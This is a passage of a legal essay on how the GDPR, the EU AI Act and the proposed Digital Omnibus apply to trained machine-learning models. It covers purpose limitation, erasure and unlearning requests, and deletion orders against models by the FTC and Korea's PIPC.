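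The consequences could be serious for a patient who later applies for a policy, or whose voice someone at the insurer recognises. Only the safeguards favour the hospital, and only slightly, because removing a name from a recording does not disguise the voice. The transfer is therefore almost certainly incompatible with the purpose for which the recordings were collected.

The result would be different if another university wanted to use the same recordings to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease. The link to psychiatric treatment is loose here too, but the exception for research applies. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that, under the EDPB's new guidelines, controllers who reuse data for research need not carry out the test. The insurer might therefore be tempted to call its own project research. Under the CNIL's criteria,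 private research without public funding must aim at new results, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a systematic method and produce something that others can reproduce or apply elsewhere. An insurer refining a secret pricing formula would struggle to meet at least the last criterion.

Suppose the hospital keeps the recordings and sends the insurer the finished model. If someone could extract a patient's data from the weights, the transfer is again a further use of personal data, and the same factors apply. The link and the context are no better than before. But the insurer could obtain only fragments of the recordings, and only by attacking the model, which it has little reason to do because it wants the scores. The likely consequences for the patients are therefore much smaller. The hospital could reduce them further by adding noise during training, or by running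 the model on its own servers and sending the insurer only the results.

Article 6(4) refers to the consequences "for data subjects", which most naturally means the people whose data the controller wants to reuse. When the hospital transfers the model, those are the patients. This reading excludes the consequences for applicants who call the insurer's hotline but were never patients at the hospital, even though the insurer bought the model to score people like them.

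So reusing the model does better on the test than reusing the recordings, although the insurer gains much the same ability to detect depression either way. Reusing the model would probably still fail because of the link and the context. But if the hospital improves the privacy protection until the weights are anonymous, the test no longer applies, and a safeguard that was one factor among five overrides the other four.

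A woman calls an insurer to discuss a policy, so the insurer needs her consent or some other justification before it analyses her voice for signs of depression. The consent of the patients whose recordings trained the model doesn't affect this, because the purpose they agreed to applied only to their own recordings.

### Models trained unlawfully

Opinion 28/2024 also deals with models that a developer had no right to train. The only GDPR breach the EDPB considers here is training without a valid legal basis. It does not discuss training for an incompatible purpose, but a developer who did this without fresh consent or a suitable law would often lack a legal basis too. The Opinion sets out three scenarios, which can be illustrated with a hospital that trained the depression model on recordings of patients without asking them.

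If the weights contain patients' data and the hospital uses the model itself, the EDPB leaves the authority to decide case by case whether training and use serve separate purposes, and how far the training's missing legal basis affects the use. The hospital can't keep using the patients' data in the model if the authority orders it to delete them. If the hospital justifies its use of the model by legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts against the hospital, for instance because the patients would not expect such use. Treating training and use as separate purposes forces a developer to justify each stage, as the ICO wants, but also lets the developer argue that a fault in the training has no effect on the use.

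If the insurer acquires the model with patients' data still in it, the insurer is responsible for ensuring that its own processing is lawful. The EDPB wants authorities to consider whether the insurer checked where the data came from and whether a court or authority had already found a breach. The greater the risk to the patients, the more thorough a check authorities may expect. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account but need not accept it as proof. All these checks concern whether the training was lawful. An insurer could carry them out carefully and find that the hospital had valid consent for everything it did, but it would not learn whether pricing insurance is compatible with that consent unless it also asked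 about the purpose.

If the hospital makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training should not affect that operation. The training also should not make the insurer's processing of its calls unlawful.

If training a model without any legal basis does not restrict its use once it is anonymous, then training it lawfully for a limited purpose can hardly do so either. The hospital may have promised its patients that their recordings would serve only clinical research. That promise applies to what the hospital does with the recordings, including training the model and making it anonymous. Once the model is anonymous, the GDPR gives the patients no say in whether the hospital sells it to an insurer.

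There is a reasonable case for the EDPB's view. Data protection law protects people by regulating information about them, and if nobody can recover anything about Anna from the model, it is hard to say which of her data the insurer is misusing. The rule also gives developers a strong reason to make their models anonymous, which benefits everyone in the training data. The authority can still act on the original training, and national law may go further. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules, though it is unclear whether this would cover anonymous weights. But none of these powers would help against a hospital that trained its model lawfully and then sold it, because the hospital would have broken no rule.

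### Attaching the purpose to the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap with "purpose limitation for models", set out in a January 2024 preprint and a 2025 journal article. Their rule for models allows people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Their rule for datasets requires anyone who trains a model on a dataset to prove the purpose for which the data were originally collected, and to keep to it. Both rules apply even if the data and the weights are anonymous. The first would stop the hospital from selling the depression model to the insurer, and the second would stop the insurer from training its own model on anonymised recordings.

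Before training, the developer would have to declare the model's purpose, check that it matches the purpose of the data, and assess other possible uses of the model, including unintended ones. The hospital would declare psychiatric diagnosis and treatment as the purpose and note that insurers and employers might also want to use the model.

The declared purpose would bind everyone who later uses, modifies or republishes the model, an important advantage over a contract, which normally binds only the parties to it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that misuse may happen years later, after one company has bought another and inherited its models. The insurer also could not avoid the rule by building the depression model into a larger one.

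Unlike the GDPR's rule, the proposal is mainly meant to protect the applicants and society more widely. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard the ability to score almost anyone's voice as a form of power. They think the law should control it before anyone uses it, because people rarely sue over a single unfair score, and each case is hard to prove and often involves little damage. They also worry that patients will stop volunteering for research if they cannot trust hospitals to keep the results within medicine. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how many would refuse.

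If the developer's assessment reveals possible high-risk uses, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register and could not publish the weights without permission from a supervisory authority. The authority might insist on "hosted access" instead, where the developer keeps the weights and lets approved users send queries. The developer could then refuse the insurer or cut it off. For models that circulate freely, the proposal relies on the authority noticing that somebody is using a copy for the wrong purpose. An insurer that quietly runs the model inside its pricing software would not register that use.

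### Models with no single purpose

The proposal suits the depression model well, because the hospital collected one kind of data for one reason. It is much harder to apply to a language model trained on the public web. People posted recipes, obituaries and complaints about landlords for their own reasons, and hardly any did so to help train a chatbot. A strict reading of the rule for datasets would prohibit training on nearly all of this material. If an authority accepted "general assistance" as a compatible purpose, the rule would permit almost everything.

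Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would generally expect registration for exceptionally large models and for models that could serve one of the high-risk purposes in the AI Act. Sorting job applications is one of those purposes, and any capable language model can do it, so practically every general-purpose model would be registered. This would give authorities an overview they now lack, but an entry that lists the purpose as answering questions and writing text would not help anyone recognise misuse.

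Declaring what a general-purpose model is not for would be more workable. The CNIL's recommendation to mention excluded functions and conditions of use is close to this approach. A developer could state, for example, that nobody may use the model to infer health conditions from speech or to price insurance. An authority can check compliance with a specific prohibition more easily than compliance with a vague purpose. But somebody has to think of the misuse in advance, and the uses that worry Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are often ones nobody considered when the project began.

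### Overlap with the AI Act

A second objection is that the AI Act already regulates purposes. It sorts AI systems by risk, and a system's category depends largely on its "intended purpose", as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argued in January 2024, before the final text was public, that this gives providers too much control because they can choose a harmless description. They also objected that the rules mostly begin to apply when a system reaches the market, and that the Act does not treat the transfer of a model as a risk.

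The final Act addresses part of this. It classifies the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, and a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An insurer using the depression model to price such policies could not keep calling it a research tool, and would have to manage the risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. The AI Act would then allow it to go ahead. The provider of a high-risk system has to be open about why the training data were originally collected, but, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier observe, the new purpose need not be compatible with the old one. The Act and the proposal overlap in their paperwork, and the proposal would use the Act's database and AI Office, but they differ on whether the purpose for which patients gave their data can prevent the sale.

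Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, also criticises the AI Act in an October 2026 paper for the Swedish law firm Lawgent, which summarises his conclusions in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). He argues that the exceptions in Article 10 weaken purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data where people need them most. One exception lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Without it, a provider would find it harder to discover that its system treats some groups unfairly, which is the conflict that Biega and Finck described. Korff also sees no justification for exempting research and commercial testing before a system goes on sale, an objection similar to the complaint that the Act's rules begin too late.

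Korff has more faith in the GDPR. According to Lawgent, he thinks the regulation, as the courts and authorities interpret it, already strictly limits automated decisions. If so, an applicant could challenge the insurer when it sets her premium, and there would be less need to control the model beforehand. A challenge works best when she knows that a model has scored her voice. If the insurer hides the diagnosis inside a larger model, she may never find out, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have the stronger argument for stopping the transfer.

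### The cost to useful reuse

Critics have long seen purpose limitation as an obstacle to innovation. Biega and Finck quote Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova, who wrote in 2016 that data need to be "reused for different purposes over and over again" for big data to reach their potential. The same argument applies to models, which are expensive to train and cheap to copy. Suppose a crisis helpline wants to use the depression model to identify callers who may need urgent help. Few of the patients would object, but a helpline offers neither diagnosis nor treatment in the usual sense.

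The answer depends on how strictly one reads the proposal. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier define the rule for models in terms of the exact purposes for which the data were collected, which might exclude the helpline. Elsewhere, and in the short version of the dataset rule on their project page, they require only that the purposes be compatible. This looser reading would probably allow the helpline but still exclude the insurer. They also distinguish between public and private benefit. Many lawyers accept broad consent in medical research because society gains from the results, but this reasoning doesn't extend to a company that reuses the model for profit.

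Even the looser reading leaves a practical difficulty. With ordinary personal data, a controller whose new purpose is incompatible can go back to the people concerned and ask for consent. But if the hospital has protected its patients by making the recordings anonymous, it no longer knows whom to ask. The model would then remain tied to its first purpose for good, however worthwhile a new use might be, unless somebody else could approve the change. The AI Office could do this, since Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier already want it to check that later uses are compatible with the registered purpose. It could start from the factors in Article 6(4), but it would have to consider the consequences for callers and insurance applicants as well as for the patients.

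## What must a developer do when a person asks to be erased from a model?

Suppose Anna withdraws her consent and asks the hospital to erase her from the chatbot that tells people she was treated for depression. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her grounds for erasure if the hospital has no other legal basis for keeping her data. The research exception probably won't help the hospital, because a study of a thousand patients can proceed without her data.

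The hospital can easily delete Anna's recording, transcript and diagnosis from its files. It should also search the other patients' transcripts for her name, because what her brother said about her in his interview is her personal data as well as his. It could cut the sentences about her and keep the rest of his interview.

Erasing a person's data from the chatbot's weights is much harder. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic work and regulators' guidance on correcting and erasing personal data in machine learning. They found that existing techniques still cannot meet many of the GDPR's requirements, and some of the difficulties arise before the developer changes any weights.

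### Finding Anna in the model

The hospital first has to establish what the chatbot holds about her. Her transcript is not enough to establish this, because a model may retain nothing specific from a training document, and it may also infer or invent statements about a person that appear in no document. According to Graßhoff and colleagues, the CNIL therefore expects the controller to examine the model itself, case by case.

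Nobody has a reliable way to check whether a model has retained one person's data. According to the survey, the most mature method for language models is a privacy audit with "canaries". The developer plants invented details in the training data, such as a made-up name with a made-up phone number, and later tests whether the model reveals them. This measures how readily the model leaks data in general, so it is little help with Anna's request. The audit also requires control over the training, so a hospital that had bought a finished chatbot could not run it. Anyone can ask the chatbot about Anna, but even if it reveals nothing, different questions might still draw out her details.

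The hospital might then reply that it cannot find her. Articles 11 and 12(2) of the GDPR allow it to decline for that reason if it can demonstrate that it cannot identify her. The CNIL's guidance, as quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, suggests that developers today are normally unable to identify people in a model, except in rare cases where the weights encode the data explicitly. Graßhoff and colleagues find this argument reasonable under current law but warn that a broad reading would create a dangerous loophole. A developer that never tested its model could most easily say that it had found nobody.

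People can narrow the loophole by supplying further information. Anna could send a screenshot of the chatbot naming her and her diagnosis, and the hospital could then hardly claim to be unable to find her. But people can't provide such a screenshot if only a skilled attacker could extract their data.

Graßhoff and colleagues also see a conflict between testing the model and Article 11, which they read as prohibiting controllers from processing extra information just to identify someone. That reading goes too far, because the article only says that controllers are not obliged to do so. Their related concern is more convincing, that a controller attacking its own model to look for Anna may also extract other patients' data, especially if it doesn't have the training data and has to search blindly.

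### Can Anna insist on retraining?

If the hospital finds Anna's data in the weights, it has to choose a remedy, because the GDPR does not name one. Full retraining on the corrected data is widely considered the most compliant method, but lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a person can demand it.

In a 2023 passage quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argued that a request for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17 because retraining was the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee. The CNIL, by contrast, says that a controller may "in principle" reject such a request because retraining is so expensive.

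The text of Article 17 supports Juliussen and colleagues, because cost is not among its listed exceptions. Other duties in the GDPR do take effort or cost into account. Article 19 excuses a controller from notifying recipients if that would take disproportionate effort, and Article 17(2) mentions the cost of implementation when a controller has made data public and must inform others of the request. The legislators could have qualified the duty to erase in a similar way but did not.

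The CNIL's position rests on a more general principle, stated in Recital 4 of the GDPR, that data protection is not an absolute right and must be weighed against others, including the freedom to conduct a business. A recital cannot override an article, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects this freedom, and the Charter ranks above the GDPR. A court could therefore find that Article 17 does not require a company to spend a very large sum to erase one record.

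If every valid erasure request required full retraining, a developer with millions of people in its training data would never finish retraining. But if high cost were a sufficient excuse, the more a developer spent on a model, the more easily it could refuse erasure requests. That would also reward the developer for training on personal data without preparing for people to withdraw it, which seems odd.

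The hospital would have a weak case for refusing even under the CNIL's approach. A voice model built from a thousand patients' recordings is small, and retraining it should be affordable. If the researchers made the chatbot by fine-tuning an existing language model on the interviews, they could repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving out Anna's transcript and her brother's remarks about her. Cost is a serious argument mainly for companies that train large general-purpose models from scratch.

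The argument of Juliussen and colleagues also has a gap, because some forms of exact unlearning guarantee removal while retraining only part of a model, provided the developer designed the model for this. So even a strict reading of Article 17 need not always require full retraining. It might instead require a method that guarantees removal, which would mean full retraining only for developers who have not prepared another such method.

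### Cheaper remedies

Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights, costs far less than retraining but raises legal problems. Graßhoff and colleagues report that unlearned models typically perform worse than retrained ones, and that performance can collapse as the developer removes more data. It is unclear how far this would justify refusing an erasure request. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must also maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, so it might have to choose between erasing someone and keeping the system good enough to use. Performance may also worsen mainly for particular groups of people, which would conflict with the GDPR's principle of fairness.

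There is no standard procedure for checking whether approximate unlearning has worked, yet the law requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. The hospital might have removed every trace of Anna and still be unable to prove it. Unlearning can even expose the person it is meant to protect, because someone who can query the model both before and after the change may be able to reconstruct what the developer removed.

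The cheapest remedy is a filter that stops the chatbot from talking about Anna. Graßhoff and colleagues report that the CNIL, in its guidance, accepts filters as a fallback when all other measures are disproportionate. They are sceptical of filters because the data stay in the weights and people have found ways around such filters. They cite researchers who proposed filters as an alternative to unlearning but conceded that these "would not satisfy definitions of unlearning".

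Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, likewise conclude that approximate unlearning and output suppression often fall short of what the GDPR's right to erasure requires. They still see a use for both. They recommend that companies use filters for everyday safety and, for legally significant requests, exact or certified unlearning, which leaves a record an auditor can check. They also want remedies to be proportionate to the harm, ranging from targeted unlearning to destroying the entire model.

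None of these sources claims that a filter erases anything, so the CNIL's fallback is best understood as what a controller must still do for someone after a justified refusal. If the hospital only installs a filter, it has refused at least part of Anna's request and should tell her so. Telling her that it had "deleted" her from the chatbot would be misleading. The hospital would also have to keep her name on a block list for as long as the chatbot is in use, so it would go on processing her data in order to stop the chatbot from mentioning her.

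### Answering within the time limit

If the hospital needs longer than the usual month to answer, Article 12 of the GDPR requires it to tell Anna why before that month is over. If it refuses her request, it must give its reasons within the same month and tell her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

The hospital's reason for refusing determines what she can dispute. If it says that it cannot find her in the model, she can send more evidence. If it says that the model is anonymous, an authority can ask for the documentation the EDPB expects. If it says that retraining would cost too much, she may need a court to decide whether cost can justify a refusal at all.

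The developer has one to three months to answer the request, but must erase the data "without undue delay", and the GDPR does not say how long that is for a model. A company that regularly trains new models might offer to leave Anna's data out of the next one and to filter the current one until then. This seems a sensible compromise if the next model is due in a few weeks and the company then withdraws the old one. It is much less convincing if the old model stays in use for years. Some models never have a final version, because the developer keeps training them on new data. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a request concerning one version affects all the later ones, since each version builds on those before it.

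If the hospital has given the weights to others, it must normally notify them too. According to the survey, the CNIL would expect the hospital to send them an updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only that version.

### Objecting before training

Leaving a record out of a training run takes almost no effort, but removing it from the finished model can mean repeating the run. People are therefore in a much better position if they can act before training starts. Where the developer relies on legitimate interests, people can do this by using their right to object.

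For example, the DPC, Ireland's data protection authority, says in a statement that LinkedIn should have notified users of their right to object to AI training, which they can exercise with a switch in their account settings. The DPC also required LinkedIn to submit a report within five months of starting to process the data, with an updated evaluation of how well its safeguards were working.

The DPC supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report on this work from 2021 to 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes a voluntary procedure, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss new products with the DPC before processing any data. This is the right time to provide for objections, because the DPC can still get a company to add a switch or postpone the training.

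In one respect such a switch goes further than Article 21 requires, because people need not give grounds. But it covers only a user's own data on the service, so the company can still train on posts about her by a colleague who leaves his switch on. It also doesn't affect models the company has already trained. People who have no account, but whose data a developer has collected from the web, have no switch, so they have to find out who holds their data and write to each company.

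### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus could change the answer to a request like Anna's. One part of it, which postpones deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. The part on data protection is not yet law. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the Council's position of 21 October in more detail. The main differences are these:

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
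|---|---|---|---|
| AI training based on legitimate interests | Common, but disputed | Expressly allowed (Article 88c) | Expressly allowed (Article 88bis) |
| Right to object | Article 21, on personal grounds | Unconditional | Article 21 |
| Sensitive data left in a model | Prohibited unless an exception in Article 9 applies | Allowed if the developer removes what it finds or, where that takes disproportionate effort, blocks it | Allowed only for incidental leftovers, with a similar duty to remove or block |
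| Definition of personal data | Any information relating to an identifiable person | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new rule on pseudonymised data |

### Sensitive data left in a model

Suppose a neighbour mentioned Anna's depression on a public forum, and a company collected the post, along with billions of others, to train a language model. The company has no interest in her health, but it has processed health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits unless a specific exception applies. A developer that trains on large amounts of web text can hardly avoid processing such data.

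The Commission's solution is a new exception, with conditions in a new Article 9(5). According to a recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (draft, February 2026), the developer would have to take effective measures to keep sensitive data out, and maintain appropriate measures for as long as the system or model exists. If the developer still found such data, it would have to remove them. If removal required disproportionate effort, it would instead have to prevent the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties. The recital's main example of disproportionate effort is re-engineering the model to remove data it has memorised.

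Removing something from the weights nearly always means changing the model, so the fallback of filtering could easily become the normal procedure. Filters, which now count as an emergency measure at most, would then have a basis in the GDPR. The Council's position may be stricter. In Cornelißen's summary, a developer may use blocking when removal is technically impossible. If the final law sets that condition, high cost alone would not justify blocking, because a developer that still has its training data can always retrain.

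The exception would not help the hospital. According to the February draft, it does not apply where sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, and a model that predicts depression needs diagnoses. The hospital would still have to rely on one of the existing exceptions, such as explicit consent.

The effect on erasure requests is less clear. Article 9(5) would lift a prohibition on processing, which is separate from the right to erasure in Article 17. If Anna successfully objected to the company's use of the forum post, she could still demand erasure. The company would probably reply that if blocking is good enough for a diagnosis, it must be good enough for a phone number, and the CNIL's view of retraining costs would gain some support. Anna's lawyer could answer that the legislators created a fallback for the prohibition but not for the right to erasure. It would be better if the final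 text settled this. Either way, once Anna's letter has shown the company that its model reveals her depression, the company can no longer say that it has not identified any sensitive data.

### Legitimate interests

Many companies already rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training AI, so Cornelißen sees Article 88bis more as confirming a disputed practice than as creating a new one. On this reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because that legal basis requires it.

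noyb reads the text very differently. It says that the law would automatically assume an overriding interest whenever a company uses data "in the context of AI", even if the data are decades old or belong to people who were never its customers. The February draft gives some support to the milder reading, since it says that all other conditions for legitimate interests continue to apply, though the wording may have changed by October. noyb's concern about the practical effect is still reasonable. If the GDPR names AI training as a legitimate use, companies will find it easier to win the weighing of interests, and people who object will find it harder.

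The two also disagree about the safeguards. According to Cornelißen, the Council wants the right to object to apply to all processing for AI, whatever the legal basis. noyb replies that Article 21 would apply even if the Council's text did not refer to it. That is correct for training based on legitimate interests, where the text gives people no new right. But if Cornelißen is right, people could also object where a company relies on a contract with them, which Article 21 does not currently allow.

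The EU's data protection authorities are less hostile to the idea than noyb is. Agence Europe (2026) reports that in February the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported a provision on legitimate interests, provided it included safeguards. They objected much more strongly to the narrower definition of personal data. White quotes the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

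The Council has dropped that change, but part of it returns in a new Article 25a. Under it, Cornelißen explains, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. This is close to what the CJEU decided in the Single Resolution Board case. A company that trained a model on coded interviews from the hospital might then tell Anna that it holds no personal data about her. The hospital would still have to deal with her request, and if the company passed the data to someone able to identify her, the GDPR would apply to that transfer.

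### The case for the reform

Supporters of the reform mainly want legal certainty and lower costs. An official statement by Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, promises that the changes will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness, though White does not quote him on erasure. The argument for certainty in particular is good, because if companies cannot tell whether their training is lawful, the cautious ones hold back while others carry on, and people's data are no safer.

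Some people who want simpler rules think the reform does too little. The blog post *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that the Council had moved much of the substance into recitals and EDPB guidance, which don't bind anyone the way an article does. Lokke Moerel wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned, but White reports that she thinks the Commission's proposals on AI training "miss the mark" and create more problems than they solve.

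The member states have changed course on this. In April 2026 a Council draft rejected Article 88c, a decision that Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described as final. Denmark complained to the Council that, without the article and with the changes to the exception for sensitive data, it was hard to see any real simplification for AI. By October the article was back. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia still objected because the GDPR is supposed to treat all technologies alike. Spain wanted to require companies to justify using real people's data.

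### Germany's vote and the timetable

Reports conflict on how Germany voted on 21 October. noyb says the Council approved the text with German support, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The second account is more specific, and Germany's reported complaints make it plausible. Germany had wanted an impact assessment and a different rule on cookie banners, and according to Cornelißen its main criticism was weak protection of trade secrets. None of these complaints concerns AI training, so Germany may have supported Article 88bis and still voted against the package. Ströbele Romero describes Germany as the country pressing hardest for further changes to the GDPR, including exemptions for some companies, charities and individuals.

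Parliament still has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission. MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* gives February 2027 as the target for that vote. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker* lists a preparatory vote in November on an opinion by the committee for the internal market and consumer protection.

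The two members of Parliament in charge of the text disagree strongly. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Ströbele Romero reports that Salla is campaigning for this point in Parliament, so the rules on AI training are likely to remain among the most contested parts of the package.

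## What have regulators and courts ordered done to trained models?

If Anna complains to a data protection authority and it finds that the hospital broke the law, it can stop the processing, fine the hospital or order it to erase data, and it can act for all the patients at once. But the first orders to destroy models came from the United States, which has no general federal law on purpose limitation.

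### The American deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers in the US, relies mostly on a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises to use data for one purpose and then uses it for another has deceived its customers, so the FTC can hold it to its stated purpose. The FTC has a weaker case against a company that promised little.

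The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data to profile voters, through a personality quiz that falsely assured users it would not collect their names. In November 2019 the FTC ordered the company to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations derived from" it (quoted in Lee 2025, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*). This was the FTC's first model deletion order. Lawyers also call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the older rule that wrongdoers must hand over their profits. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed and did not defend itself, so the order had little practical effect beyond setting a precedent.

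Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, extracted millions of faces from its users' pictures and combined them with faces from public datasets to develop face recognition technology that it marketed to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* explains that the 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had developed from them, and to get users' express consent before using face recognition on their pictures. The order covered the models even though some of their training data came from public sources.

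WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW had collected data from children under 13 without properly informing their parents or getting their consent. In March 2022 WW agreed to pay 1.5 million dollars, delete the data and destroy any models it had developed with that data. It had to confirm the destruction in writing, under penalty of perjury. The FTC's *Programmatic Advances in the Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2025), the agency's own list of its achievements, describes this as its first order to delete models trained on unlawfully obtained children's data.

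A sworn statement involves no technical inspection, but whoever signs it risks prosecution for lying. It is reasonable evidence that a company has destroyed a whole model, because the company knows which files it deleted. It would be much weaker evidence that WW had removed one child's data from a model it kept, because the signer might honestly believe the removal had worked and be wrong.

The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was different because the agency objected mainly to how the company had used a face recognition system. Rite Aid had used the system, which came from an outside supplier, to look for suspected shoplifters, and it had wrongly flagged innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and, as Lee quotes the order,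 "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid had to ask third parties that had received the data to do the same.

Lee points out that the models derived from Rite Aid's data may not include the model that caused the harm. If the supplier had trained its system only on other people's faces, the order would not have stopped it from selling the same system to another chain. The request to third parties is also weaker than an order, because they were not parties to the case.

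According to Lee, by March 2025 the FTC had required model deletion in at least nine settlements after Cambridge Analytica. The FTC's own list also includes a ban on keeping data indefinitely for future AI training, from a 2023 case about children's voice recordings that Amazon had stored from Alexa.

### The photos from OkCupid

The most recent American case, which went differently, involved the dating site OkCupid and Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. In 2014 Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to an OkCupid co-founder that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data". According to the FTC, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information, and placed no restrictions on what Clarifai could do with them. Clarifai used the photos, which people had uploaded to find a date, to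 train models. OkCupid's privacy policy had promised to share data only with certain kinds of partner, or after giving users a chance to opt out.

The FTC opened its investigation after a newspaper report in 2019 and announced a settlement in March 2026. The settlement permanently bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, including the purposes for which they collect and use it. The terms the FTC listed do not require anyone to delete data or models. There was no fine because the FTC has no authority to impose penalties for these violations, as Reuters reported in *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* (2026).

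Clarifai deleted the data anyway, as it certified to the FTC on 7 April in a document seen by Reuters. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman called her criticism baseless.

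So users got roughly what a deletion order would have given them, but with less assurance. The certificate Reuters describes covers the data, but the statement about the models went to a politician's office. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody outside knows whether other models derived from them survive elsewhere. The FTC never issued an order about the models, so the owners of any that survive are not breaching one.

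### Alipay's scoring model

South Korea's case against Alipay is the closest so far to the story of the hospital and the insurer. Apple had hired Alipay, a payment company, to calculate a "non-sufficient funds" score, which estimated whether a customer would have enough money to cover their App Store purchases. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, supplied the data, which its customers had given it in order to pay for things.

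PIPC (2025), the announcement by South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, reports that Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about 16 million users on three occasions between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people. The data included account balances, the number of recent payments and transfers, and scrambled phone numbers and email addresses. Kakao Pay even sent data about Android users, and iPhone users made up less than a fifth of the total.

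In January 2025 the PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about 4.2 million dollars) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model but did not fine it. The PIPC explained that Alipay had built the model on unlawfully transferred data and that destroying it would address the root cause of the violations. The announcement includes no procedure for proving that the model has been destroyed.

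Kakao Pay's formal breach was sending personal data abroad without users' consent, so the PIPC did not need to decide whether credit scoring was compatible with processing payments. But the purpose mattered when Kakao Pay challenged its penalty in the Seoul Administrative Court, which ruled against the company in June 2026, according to Edaily. The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the court held that Alipay had been working for Apple. Apple used the scores to decide whether to approve payments and whether to bill purchases individually or together. Kakao Pay had therefore given its customers' data to another company for that company's own purposes, and could not describe this as ordinary outsourcing.

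IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* contrasts the Alipay order with the 2021 case of Scatter Lab, which had trained a chatbot on private messages people submitted to its relationship advice apps. The Scatter Lab case established that Korean data protection law applies to training data, but it resulted mainly in a fine. In the Alipay case, the regulator also removed what the company had gained from the data.

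### What European authorities may order

Article 58(2) of the GDPR lets authorities fine a controller, restrict or ban its processing, and order it to comply with the regulation or erase personal data. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, if a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased separately, the authority may order the erasure of the entire dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. In judging proportionality, it may consider whether the developer could remedy the infringement in another way, such as by retraining the model.

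Suppose the hospital had trained its depression model on recordings of a thousand patients, only fifty of whom had not consented. Erasing those fifty recordings would not change the weights, so the authority would have to address the model separately. It could order the hospital to retrain on the other 950 recordings, which would cost little and harm the research far less than destroying the model for good.

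An American deletion order can reach further than a European one in one respect, because the FTC only has to show that the company built the model with data it should not have used, not that the model still contains anyone's data. In Europe, a developer whose model passes the EDPB's anonymity test can argue that no personal data are left to erase, so it is less clear that an authority could order the weights destroyed.

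### The Italian fine on OpenAI

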